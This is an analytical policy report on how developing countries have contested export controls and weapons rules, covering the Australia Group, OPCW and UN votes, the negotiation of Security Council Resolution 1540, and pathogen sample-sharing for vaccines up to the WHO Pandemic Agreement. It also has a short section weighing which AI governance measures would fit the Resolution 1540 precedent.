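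In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the attacks did not revive the protocol. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke off for a year. The Australia Group, however, tightened its rules in June 2002, adopting the catch-all rule and extending controls to much smaller fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow microbes. It could do this within months because its members needed only one another's agreement.

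States have since returned to the old bargain between inspections and cooperation. In 2022 the Biological Weapons Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and international cooperation on its agenda. At its 2026 plenary the Australia Group supported this work, including a proposed mechanism for cooperation and assistance, but said nothing about giving up controls in exchange.

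### The joint statements at the OPCW

At the OPCW in The Hague, the non-aligned members of the Chemical Weapons Convention take a joint position on trade with China, and it barely changes from one meeting to the next. In March 2024 they called for the "removal of any discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral coercive measures against other States Parties", which they described as "contrary to the letter and spirit of the Convention" and damaging to trust among its members. They had used the same words a year earlier (Non-Aligned Movement and China, 2023) and repeated them in November 2025 (Non-Aligned Movement and China, 2025) and March 2026 (Non-Aligned Movement and China, 2026).

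The March 2026 statement condemned Iran for attacking seven other non-aligned states, but its passage on trade was unchanged. This may mean that the complaint has deep support, or equally that diplomats copy the paragraph from the last statement because nobody objects to it.

The passages on Article XI never mention the Australia Group. Their example is "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions, and the March 2026 statement includes a long complaint about an attempted fuel blockade of Cuba. Export licensing and sanctions are parts of the same problem for countries under American sanctions. The wording is also broad enough that countries like Ghana or Peru can support it even if they have never been refused an export.

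Most of the specific requests are about help. The bloc wants:

- a plan of action for Article XI, which it first proposed in 2007
- a report on the gaps in carrying out a 2011 decision that set an agreed framework for the article
- steady funding for the OPCW's cooperation programmes, with the programme for Africa paid from the regular budget
- a special fund that could keep cooperation money which the organisation has not spent.

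In 2023 the bloc expressed "deep concern" that the OPCW had moved about €2.1 million out of its cooperation programme since 2015, including only about €60,000 in 2021. Even the bloc's modest requests progress slowly. A drafting committee had finished tidying a list of ideas for carrying out Article XI by March 2023, but three years later the bloc was still suggesting that the treaty's members consider the list for possible approval.

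These governments do accept some discrimination in trade, since the same statements insist that states outside the treaty "should not derive any benefit" from it. As in the nuclear debates, the bloc is defending the privileges of membership and objects to suppliers treating members like outsiders.

### China's resolutions at the General Assembly

Votes are a better measure than joint statements of how widely governments share the complaint. In 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, proposing a nonbinding resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology.

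The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft resolution on 3 November 2021 by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, the United Nations reported. Viet Nam supported it, citing every state's right to receive technology for peaceful purposes. Switzerland voted against it, arguing that two paragraphs wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export controls. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021).

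More countries voted with China than against it, but the result was weak for a resolution presented as representing developing countries. Votes against and abstentions totalled 85, more than the votes in favour. Even if every vote in favour except China's and Russia's had come from a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, more than 40 other members would have abstained, voted no or stayed away. At least 11 of the 53 votes against came from outside the Australia Group, which has 42 member countries.

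China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named 27 sponsors, among them Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Syria, Ethiopia and Algeria. The UN General Assembly's draft of 2024 had 28, with Nigeria and Rwanda among the new names, but not Ethiopia or Algeria. India, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Egypt were on neither list. A state can vote for a text that it does not sponsor, but backing from these five would have shown that the large developing countries wanted to fight over the issue.

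Some of them may have objected to China as the sponsor. China has its own dispute with Washington over technology exports, and it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first text also reached the committee a few weeks after Australia, Britain and the United States announced a deal on nuclear-powered submarines. A Chinese observer attacked that deal in Huang's report on the vote for the *South China Morning Post*. A government could agree that export controls are unfair and still not want to side with China in its dispute with Washington.

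The Assembly adopted further versions in December 2022 and December 2024. In the later version, the UN General Assembly (2024) noted with concern "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" of peaceful technology. It objected to attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", meaning groups such as the Australia Group, and asked that such arrangements be transparent and inclusive.

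But the resolution's main request is mild. It urges states not to keep restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations. This wording is close to that of Article XI and also leaves open which restrictions are incompatible, so an Australia Group member that considers its licensing lawful could comply without changing anything. The resolution also acknowledges that states should not abuse the right to peaceful uses to spread weapons. For future work, it suggests a dialogue that might lead to "guiding principles".

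The Assembly adopted a fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. At the committee stage, a Chinese spokeswoman quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) had claimed broad international support. After the final vote, another Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the resolution had again passed by a wide margin, but Wan and Cao's report, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), quotes no figures from him. Readers should therefore not treat the 2021 counts as a measure of opinion in 2026.

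Guo also extended the complaint to AI, saying that it and other new technologies were advancing quickly while the gap between North and South kept growing. He criticised countries that abuse export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". The 2024 resolution covered nuclear, chemical and biological technology and did not mention AI. China can now present its objection to chip controls as part of an argument that developing countries have made for decades, which could attract governments with no stake in China's access to chips.

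### What the objections changed and who joined

The Non-Aligned Movement's objections led to aid and meetings. The OPCW has an agreed framework for Article XI, an annual workshop to review it, a centre for chemistry and technology, and an Africa programme that entered its seventh phase in January 2026. Developing countries would probably have received some of this anyway, since the organisation needs them to carry out the treaty, but decades of pressure kept cooperation on the OPCW's agenda.

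The objections did not persuade the Australia Group to exempt treaty members from its controls, submit refusals to outside review or give buyers a vote. Its most important rule change, in 2002, tightened the controls instead. The group did become more open. It publishes its lists and guidelines and offers help to any state that wants to carry out the two treaties. It also welcomes "adherents", countries that unilaterally declare that they will follow its lists and guidelines. A country can become an adherent without anyone's approval, but this does not give it a vote in the group.

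Few developing countries have become full members of the Australia Group. Argentina joined in 1993, two years after it left the Non-Aligned Movement. Mexico, which has only ever been an observer in the movement, joined in 2013. India is the only current member of the group that also belongs to the movement.

Even fewer countries have become adherents. Kazakhstan was the first, in 2015, and the next were Albania and Montenegro, in 2025. Both are trying to join the European Union, whose members all belong to the group, so they had a reason to adopt the group's lists, but an African or Asian government would not.

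Still, the group has more reach than its formal status suggests. The Australia Group says that many countries outside it use its lists in their own export controls. The lists are public and already written, and companies that trade with members have to know them. Governments can use them without conceding that the suppliers had any right to draw them up. Kazakhstan, for example, has voluntarily followed the group's rules since 2015 but co-sponsored China's resolution in 2021.

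## How Security Council Resolution 1540 was adopted

Until 2004, countries outside the supplier regimes could largely decide for themselves whether to control exports of dual-use goods. On 28 April that year, the UN Security Council removed that choice by adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors, and to control the materials used to make them. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties also bind the 176 countries that had no vote.

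The Council had made general law for all states only once before, in Resolution 1373 on terrorism in 2001. Many developing countries said in 2004 that it had no right to do so again. Yet the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, even though its seven elected members from Africa, Asia and Latin America could together have blocked it by abstaining.

### What the resolution requires

The main duties are in the first three numbered paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004). All states must:

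- give no support to "non-State actors" trying to get or use these weapons or the missiles to deliver them. A non-State actor is any person or body not acting under a state's lawful authority.

- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors to make, acquire, move or use the weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.

- keep track of weapons-related materials and guard them, police their borders, and control exports and goods in transit, with penalties for violators.

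The resolution sets no model law or minimum sentence, and it does not make any state give up weapons of its own.

### From Bush's speech to a draft

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He wanted all members to make the spread of weapons of mass destruction a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials, and he offered American help in writing the laws.

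The five permanent members then negotiated among themselves for about six months. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) compares the successive drafts, which the negotiators deliberately let other governments and campaign groups see. The first draft circulated in October 2003. A draft of 16 December called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict" (stop and search in transit), suspicious shipments. The United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative for this purpose in May 2003, but participation was voluntary and the scheme had no legal instrument to support it. By 19 December the drafters had put two paragraphs of the resolution under Chapter VII, and by January they had put all of them under it.

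The smuggling scandal now associated with the resolution became public during these talks. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist known as the father of Pakistan's bomb, had run a network that sold nuclear equipment abroad. In October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China* was stopped on its way to Libya with centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and a week later Bush cited the case when he asked the Council to act quickly.

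Washington already had the idea before the Khan scandal, but the scandal made it much harder to oppose. The nuclear treaty binds governments, whereas Khan's suppliers were businessmen in several countries, some of which had weak export laws. It is less clear that the new resolution would have covered Khan himself. Datan points out that his business was tied to the Pakistani state in ways that let officials deny knowledge of it, while the resolution applies only to people acting without a state's authority.

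China was the last permanent member to agree to the draft, in March 2004, and only after the word "interdict" had been removed. The draft then went to the ten elected members. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland, none of them on the Council, asked for a public debate, and disarmament groups lobbied for one too.

### What governments said on 22 April

More than 50 governments spoke at the debate, RFE/RL (2004) reported. The chairman asked each to keep to four minutes.

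Hardly anyone opposed the aim of keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-State actors. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, called it "of paramount importance", according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. Pakistan came closest to questioning the threat. In the UN Security Council's official record, *4950th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, called the danger real but not imminent, and thought terrorists much less likely to get a nuclear weapon than a chemical or biological one.

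A larger group of states thought the draft's aim was too narrow. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Iran, South Africa and Nigeria complained that it dealt with the spread of weapons and barely mentioned getting rid of existing ones. Their complaint partly reflected an old grievance against the five nuclear powers, which had written the draft. But New Zealand and Norway, which are not in the movement, also said that destroying the weapons was the surest way to keep them from terrorists. Britain answered that adding more subjects would risk deadlock.

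The sharpest objections concerned the Council's right to make law:

- Iran argued that the Charter makes the Council responsible for peace and gives it no authority to act as a global legislature.

- Indonesia held that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. It called it "unjust and unsustainable" for the Council to make every member change its national laws.

- India warned that the Council was taking power from the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. The Council would both write the rules and check compliance with them, and India's ambassador, Vijay Nambiar, asked who would "monitor the monitors".

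- Nepal told the Council not to act as world legislature, administration and court "bundled into one".

- Pakistan objected to the Council's membership. Five states on it keep nuclear weapons and can veto any action, so it could never enforce disarmament on them.

Some developed countries shared these worries. Switzerland would accept the Council as a lawmaker only in exceptional and urgent cases, and Japan urged caution. Not all developing countries were as worried. Singapore, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years and "time is not on our side". Algeria accepted that the Council had to act because no treaty covered the problem, provided this remained an exception.

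The sponsors replied that the Council was only setting goals and that each state would write its own laws. This is only partly convincing, because a parliament could choose the wording and the penalties but could not decide to have no law. Spain, one of the sponsors, said openly that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community".

Several critics were willing to be bound by the resolution. Brazil, Algeria and Jordan argued that Chapter VII was unnecessary because Article 25 of the Charter already requires members to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII troubled them because it also contains the Council's powers to impose sanctions and authorise force. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier, claiming authority from older Council resolutions, and Cuba feared that the new one would be used as an excuse for force in the same way. Britain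 and the United States assured the meeting that the draft was not about enforcement, and Britain added that any action against a state would need a new Council decision.

Nambiar, India's representative, said that export controls also meant "indiscriminate technology denial" to countries with legitimate social and economic needs. He added that these controls had often kept technology from responsible countries while failing to stop real proliferators, and that the Council should not prescribe norms for export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not grant India an exemption until four years later. Iran wanted the resolution's numbered paragraphs to protect peaceful trade, and China asked for a guarantee that developing countries could use and share dual-use technology. Pakistan said that nobody could impose the lists of "closed regimes" such as the Australia Group on countries outside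 them.

Of the three complaints that make up technology denial, the one about the wrong body writing the rules dominated the debate. The complaint about development was much less prominent, probably because the draft did not take away any country's goods. It required governments to monitor their own exporters, and many of those present had little to export. The Philippines described itself as a country with "nothing to proliferate" that would have the same duties as countries that had something to proliferate.

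### How the text changed

The sponsors revised the draft three times after showing it to the elected members. Some of the changes below came earlier, during the talks among the five permanent members.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | States to "interdict" them if necessary | "Cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", consistent with international law |
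| Disarmament | No mention | Two passages in the preamble |
| Follow-up | No committee at first, then one lasting six months | A committee of all Council members, lasting no longer than two years |
| Treaty rights | Protected by the eleventh paragraph | Protected by the fifth, grouped with the binding duties |

China secured the most important change, the deletion of the word "interdiction". It told the Council that the drafters had removed the word at its request. Because China had a veto, it could force a change that the Non-Aligned Movement could not, though many of the movement's members benefited from it. Not all the sponsors saw the new wording as a retreat. The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) records that, straight after the vote, the American delegate praised the Proliferation Security Initiative and invited all states to join it.

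The sponsors said from the start that the resolution was aimed at non-State actors, and critics succeeded in making this more explicit. The preamble now links the threat to terrorists on UN lists, and a footnote defines "non-State actor". Brazil also wanted to replace the word "non-proliferation" with terms such as "non-access", so that nobody could use the resolution against governments, but the sponsors refused. The third paragraph still requires states to prevent "proliferation" in general. Spain defended the word, arguing that governments can also supply terrorists.

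The resolution's fifth paragraph protects the rights and obligations of members of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, and does not change the responsibilities of the two inspection agencies. A developing country could therefore still invoke Article IV of the nuclear treaty or Article XI of the chemical one, but the paragraph does not settle the existing dispute over what those articles promise. Iran asked for more and did not get it. The sentence saying that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation is in the preamble, where it creates no duty, and is followed by a warning against using peaceful purposes as a cover for proliferation.

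The offer of assistance was even weaker. The resolution recognises that some states will need help and "invites" others to provide it "as appropriate" when asked, but it creates no fund and requires no donor to give anything. The help is for writing laws and running controls, so a country that complied fully would gain no better access to reactors, chemicals or laboratory equipment.

Pakistan also got less than it wanted on the suppliers' lists. The final text does not name any supplier regime or require states to adopt a regime's list, but a footnote defines "related materials" as items covered by national lists or by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which include groups like the Australia Group. This gave governments writing their first control list another reason to copy the suppliers' lists. South Africa, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had instead complained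 that without a clear list, customs officers would not know what to control and the rules might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

India asked for capable countries outside the Council to have seats on the resolution's committee, but the request was not granted. Critics of the use of Chapter VII were also unsuccessful, and the adopted resolution invokes Chapter VII ahead of all its operative paragraphs. Brazil voted in favor but repeated that invoking it had been unnecessary.

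### Why Pakistan voted yes

On 22 April Pakistan challenged the Council's right to make such rules, along with the draft resolution's use of Chapter VII, its proposed committee and its definitions. Six days later Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said the three revisions to the draft had "enabled Pakistan to support the resolution".

Some of Akram's reasons were about principle. He still maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", and he accepted the sponsors' assurance that national laws would be left to each state. At Pakistan's request, the sponsors had moved the five paragraphs beginning with "Decides" to the front. Akram read only those five as creating binding obligations and the rest as appeals.

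The other reasons concerned Pakistan's own position more. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the revised text made clear that no state had to join a treaty or supplier group. The revision also added the word "henceforth" to the preamble, which Pakistan took to mean that the resolution did not apply to anything before 28 April 2004, which would include Khan's sales. The committee now had a short, fixed term. By its own account, Pakistan had already met most of the requirements, and it was tightening its export laws.

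Akram then said that Pakistan would not accept inspections of its nuclear sites or share information that harmed its security, and that it would continue to build nuclear weapons and missiles. Nothing in the resolution prevented this, so Pakistan gave up little by voting for it.

A no vote would have done Pakistan more harm. Pakistan has no veto, and with only a few members still pressing for large changes, the resolution would have passed without its support. Two months after Khan's confession, Pakistan would have been the only Council member voting against a law on nuclear smuggling. It also depended on American aid, and in March Washington had announced that it would make Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. Akram mentioned none of this, but it probably influenced Pakistan's vote as much as the drafting changes, which gave the country a respectable way to agree.

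### Reports, laws and renewals

The first national reports were due on 28 October 2004, but many were late. Datan found that by spring 2005 the committee had received reports from 112 of the UN's 191 members, or about 59 per cent. It had hired four experts to read them and expected to hire four more. Nearly all UN members have since reported at least once, with North Korea the best-known exception.

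A report is weak evidence that a country has complied. The resolution called for reports on steps that states had taken "or intend to take", and Britain said in the debate that states need not finish their legislation before reporting. It is also hard to count the countries that have passed the necessary laws, because the resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws without defining either word. One government may count its general criminal code as sufficient, while another writes a special statute with a long list of controlled goods.

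Pakistan and India, the loudest critics of the Council acting as a legislature, still passed laws fairly soon. Pakistan adopted an export control act in September 2004. India adopted a law on weapons of mass destruction in mid-2005, although Nambiar had told the Council that India would not accept externally prescribed norms for its parliament. Both governments had reasons of their own to act. Pakistan had to repair its reputation after the Khan affair, and India was about to seek nuclear trade with the United States.

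Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010, six years after the resolution was adopted. In July 2025, the government used the law for a purpose beyond the concerns of 2004, requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

The delay in reporting was due more to lack of capacity than to defiance. The slowest states were mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, where few governments had a nuclear or chemical industry to regulate or officials to spare. At a Council debate in February 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said that small states found reporting difficult, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. New Zealand said the same of the Pacific islands. Some of these speakers disliked the resolution, and a government can claim to lack resources when it has other priorities. Still, a state that meant to defy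 the Council would be unlikely to ask for more help in complying.

Little assistance was available, and in 2007 Japan and Pakistan thought the committee had reached the limit of what it could provide. The committee mostly passes requests on to governments and organisations that may be able to meet them, so assistance arrives through many channels and is hard to total. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Customs Organization all offered their expertise at the debate.

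Pakistan accepted the committee on the promise that it would last "no longer than two years", but the Council kept extending it. It added two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. After two short extensions, Resolution 2663 of November 2022 prolonged the committee to 30 November 2032, so it is now due to run for more than 28 years. The Council could do this without asking the wider UN membership, and Pakistan was not on the Council for the first renewals.

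Pakistan, Algeria and the Non-Aligned Movement had also hoped that a negotiated treaty would follow. In April 2005, after seven years of talks, the General Assembly adopted a convention against nuclear terrorism, but no treaty has replaced the resolution as a whole. Governments that accept an emergency rule from the Council should therefore expect it to last. If they want it to end, they need an expiry date that the Council cannot extend by itself, and it is hard to see how they could get one.

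### Which AI controls would fit

The Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after the speech that proposed it, even though no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. The worst recent chemical and biological attacks, the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001, had together killed fewer than 20 people. The Council could move faster after an AI-enabled attack that killed thousands. But Resolution 1540 had several advantages that an AI version might lack. Treaties had already banned chemical and biological weapons and restricted nuclear ones, so the Council did not have to invent the norm. The five permanent members all wanted to keep these weapons from private groups, and the rules did not threaten their own arsenals. Most other countries had no use for the goods the resolution controlled.

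Measures that ask governments to police private actors fit the precedent best:

- **Criminal law.** The Council could require states to punish anyone who uses AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack. Where the weapon is nuclear, chemical or biological, Resolution 1540 already requires laws against making it or helping to make it, whatever tools the offender uses. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network would need a new rule.

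- **Security of models and chips.** Companies that hold the parameters of dangerous models could have to guard them against theft, much as laboratories must guard pathogens. Few developing countries have such companies, so few would feel the cost.

- **Export and transit checks.** States could have to stop chips from reaching terrorist groups. Here South Africa's warning from 2004 applies: terrorists buy through front companies, so officials need intelligence about the real customer more than they need a longer list. Resolution 1540 does not oblige anyone to share it.

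Reporting on data centres' customers is a harder case. It resembles the accounting duties in Resolution 1540 in that the state supervises a private business, but the customers are mostly banks, universities and software companies, and governments would want to know who sees the reports. Many states could probably accept the rule if the reports went only to a national regulator, but sending them to Washington or to a Council committee would revive the 2004 objections about who monitors whom.

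Resolution 1540 is not a precedent for a cap on compute or a licence that foreign governments could refuse. Such rules would limit what states themselves may build and buy, whereas the resolution left states' own programmes alone and protected their treaty rights. No AI treaty promises peaceful access, so a similar clause would have nothing to protect, and developing countries would first have to ask for such a promise. The resolution is not a precedent for international inspection of data centres either, because Pakistan's vote for it depended on the absence of inspections.

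A ban on publishing open-weight models would apply to private actors, the companies and researchers who publish them, but it would deny the newest models to every ministry, hospital and start-up that relies on free ones, as well as to terrorists. When Nambiar complained about technology denial in 2004, he could point to little in the draft resolution. A ban on open-weight models would give that complaint a clear target, and governments that gave up almost nothing by accepting Resolution 1540 would have something to lose.

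## Virus samples in exchange for vaccines, from 2007 to the Pandemic Agreement

Most of the governments that objected to nuclear and chemical export controls had little that the suppliers needed. Indonesia had samples of a deadly influenza virus, and in 2007 it stopped sending them to laboratories of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. It wanted a share of any vaccines that companies made from them. In 2011 WHO's member states accepted a version of this exchange for influenza, and have since tried to extend it to other germs that could cause a pandemic.

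### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

The virus was H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. By the end of 2006 it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Health officials feared a mutation that would let it pass easily from person to person.

National laboratories sent virus samples to a surveillance network that WHO coordinates. The network's reference laboratories, mostly in rich countries, studied the samples, prepared strains suitable for vaccines and gave these to drug companies free of charge. The companies could sell the vaccines at whatever price they could get.

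Indonesia learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking permission. Under WHO's guidance at the time, the network would not pass samples to outsiders unless the country of origin agreed, so Indonesia's complaint was procedural as well as economic.

Indonesia's economic complaint was that it could not afford the finished vaccine. A lower price might not have helped much, because the world's factories could make only perhaps 500 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine a year. Several rich governments had also signed advance contracts for pandemic vaccine, which would have left Indonesia among the last to receive it, even though it had supplied the virus.

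Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over the virus under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises states' rights over their biological resources. In February 2007 her ministry signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter to exchange samples for help in making vaccines. Indonesia sent WHO a few samples later that year but did not resume routine sharing.

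Critics, among them the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke, replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Laboratories need recent samples to spot dangerous mutations, check that antiviral drugs still work and keep vaccine strains up to date. Some critics also made a weaker, legal argument that WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks required Indonesia to share samples. Those rules require governments to report information but do not mention samples.

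The critics were right about the danger. H5N1 did not start spreading easily between people, but nobody could have known in 2007 that it wouldn't. However, the critics had no good answer to Indonesia's complaint about vaccines. If Indonesia had resumed sharing samples without conditions, it would have relied on the goodwill of the same companies and governments as before.

### A pandemic in the middle of the talks

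In May 2007 WHO's member states adopted a resolution on virus sharing and access to vaccines, and negotiations followed. Developing countries wanted a standard contract requiring anyone who received samples to provide benefits in return, while developed countries wanted to avoid binding obligations. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* cites a news report that developed countries were worried about losing their ability to order vaccine in advance.

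The talks were still deadlocked in spring 2009, when a different influenza virus, H1N1, began to spread around the world. The pandemic did not change either side's position. Affected countries shared their samples and got no promise of vaccine in return. According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains had the virus within days of its arrival at WHO's reference centres.

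Rich countries then bought most of the H1N1 vaccine. Governments and companies pledged about 200 million doses for poorer countries, and WHO delivered about 78 million of them, mostly in 2010, after the worst of the pandemic had passed. The virus was mild for most people, which limited the harm.

The 2009 pandemic suggests that an emergency may not make governments settle a dispute about benefits. It weakened the developing countries' position, because they shared the samples before anyone had agreed on terms. The member states reached a deal only in 2011, after the pandemic was over.

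### The 2011 influenza framework

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, as Indonesia had demanded, and puts virus sharing and benefit-sharing "on an equal footing". It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal flu.

The framework is not a treaty. Its binding force comes from contracts and it also relies on a yearly payment:

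- Laboratories inside WHO's network use one standard contract when they send samples to one another.

- Anyone outside the network who receives a sample has to sign a second contract, with WHO. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list. The first option in WHO's *SMTA 2*, the model contract, is to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine. Another is to reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. Manufacturers can also license their technology to developing countries.

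- Manufacturers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network together pay WHO $28 million a year. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* says the money goes to preparedness, to the response in a pandemic and to running the framework.

The vaccine percentages apply to "real-time production", meaning doses as they leave the factory. Without this condition, a company could fill its rich customers' orders first and send WHO its share a year later.

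WHO has signed 15 contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with large makers of diagnostic tests and 76 with research institutions, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. Research institutions do not have to offer anything, but 29 did, mostly training.

WHO says these contracts secure about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available in 2009. This estimate may be out of date, since according to Access Accelerated's *NCD Resource Library*, WHO made the same claim in June 2017, when it had only 11 contracts with these manufacturers.

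The framework has delivered money and training, but no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so it has not yet had to deliver the promised vaccine doses. Industry had contributed $198 million by about 2020, according to *COVID-19*, an article on WHO's role in pandemics. Most manufacturers pay, although *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports some frustration that WHO gives their views on spending too little weight.

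A 2019 study in the *Milbank Quarterly* concluded that in a pandemic the framework would probably secure the virus samples but was highly unlikely to secure the promised benefits, according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*.

The contracts also have a gap, because they apply to physical samples and the framework's definition of those samples leaves out genetic sequence data, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains. A company that can build what it needs from a published sequence may never receive a sample, so it may never have to sign a contract.

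### COVID-19 as the test

The framework covered only influenza, so it gave developing countries no claim on COVID-19 vaccines. Early in January 2020 Chinese scientists put the virus's genome in a public database, and companies began designing vaccines from it before they had samples. David Reddy, who heads the drug industry's international federation, said this open sharing "worked incredibly well", according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Open sharing did help companies develop vaccines quickly.

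Lambert (2026) reports in *Pandemic treaty negotiations are at an impasse* that seven months into the vaccination campaigns, about 80 per cent of doses had gone to high-income countries and 1 per cent to low-income ones. Negotiators from the poorest countries remember the 1 per cent figure. The 80 per cent probably includes upper-middle-income countries such as China, since WHO's director-general gave a similar share for both groups together in August 2021.

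Governments had tried to prevent this through COVAX, a scheme that WHO ran with two vaccine organisations. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under half. Rich countries had already bought much of the early supply. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, then held back exports for most of 2021 because its own epidemic was so severe. A developing country with a vaccine industry had acted much as rich countries did, and its decision showed that a contract with a manufacturer could not guarantee supply if the manufacturer's government stopped the shipment.

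South Africa had another reason for resentment. In November 2021 its scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa, which hurt the region's economies. Many Africans were still waiting for a first vaccine dose. After that, governments in the region had little reason to rely on voluntary promises again.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

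WHO's member states began negotiating a broader treaty during the pandemic and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its Article 12 sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Governments would quickly share samples and sequence data from pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and participating manufacturers would share the products they make using those samples and data.

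In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO to buy at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

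In the first full draft of February 2023, the 20 per cent share was only one of several options manufacturers could choose, as KEI (2023), an American group that works on access to medicines, pointed out. By 2025 a share of production had become a fixed commitment for participating manufacturers, which *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, from Geneva's Graduate Institute, calls one of the developing countries' key requests. Developing countries did less well on technology transfer, the last dispute to be settled. Some governments wanted it to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. The adopted text leaves transfers to mutual agreement.

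No manufacturer owes anything under the Pandemic Agreement yet. The negotiators postponed the details of Article 12 to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to MyJoyOnline. Only participating manufacturers will contribute to the promised share, so its size depends on how many join. The annex will determine what makes them join.

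### The dispute over the annex

Talks on the annex began in July 2025. In May 2026 the member states gave themselves another year, and that July they had two models in front of them. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes both:

| | Africa Group's "federated" model | European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data are held | In national and regional institutions, under the control of the countries that provide them | In existing laboratories and databases, linked by common rules |
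| Who can use the data | Users who have accepted binding terms | Different users by different routes, some of them open |
| When benefit-sharing duties begin | Before access | At a point that depends on the user and the purpose |
| Main concern | Companies will take the data and give nothing back | Paperwork will slow research and drive users away |

The Africa Group's main ally is the Group for Equity, 33 countries that include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, led by these two groups, submitted draft contracts. These countries also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, grant non-exclusive licences and transfer technology. The European Union, Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea are on the other side, according to the Third World Network, a campaign group cited in Hindustan Times' *WHO’s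 pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*.

Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, complained in September that the annex was "ideologically driven" and was holding the whole agreement hostage. He also rejected the developing countries' "transactional approach" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Indonesia answered a week later that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

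Both models include legally binding contracts, according to Buder, and the May 2026 decision tells negotiators to develop them, so some press reports overstate the disagreement when they say that the EU opposes contracts altogether. The EU objects to making every user sign full terms at the start, including university researchers who may never produce anything to sell. Its concern about speed is reasonable, because a scientist studying how a virus enters human cells has to combine the virus's sequence with data on human proteins, which is harder when the virus data are in a closed system.

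WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, said some countries doubt that drug companies would have the capacity and motivation to take part without a guaranteed return on their investment (Daily Tribune, *Final talks on pandemic treaty begins*, 2026).

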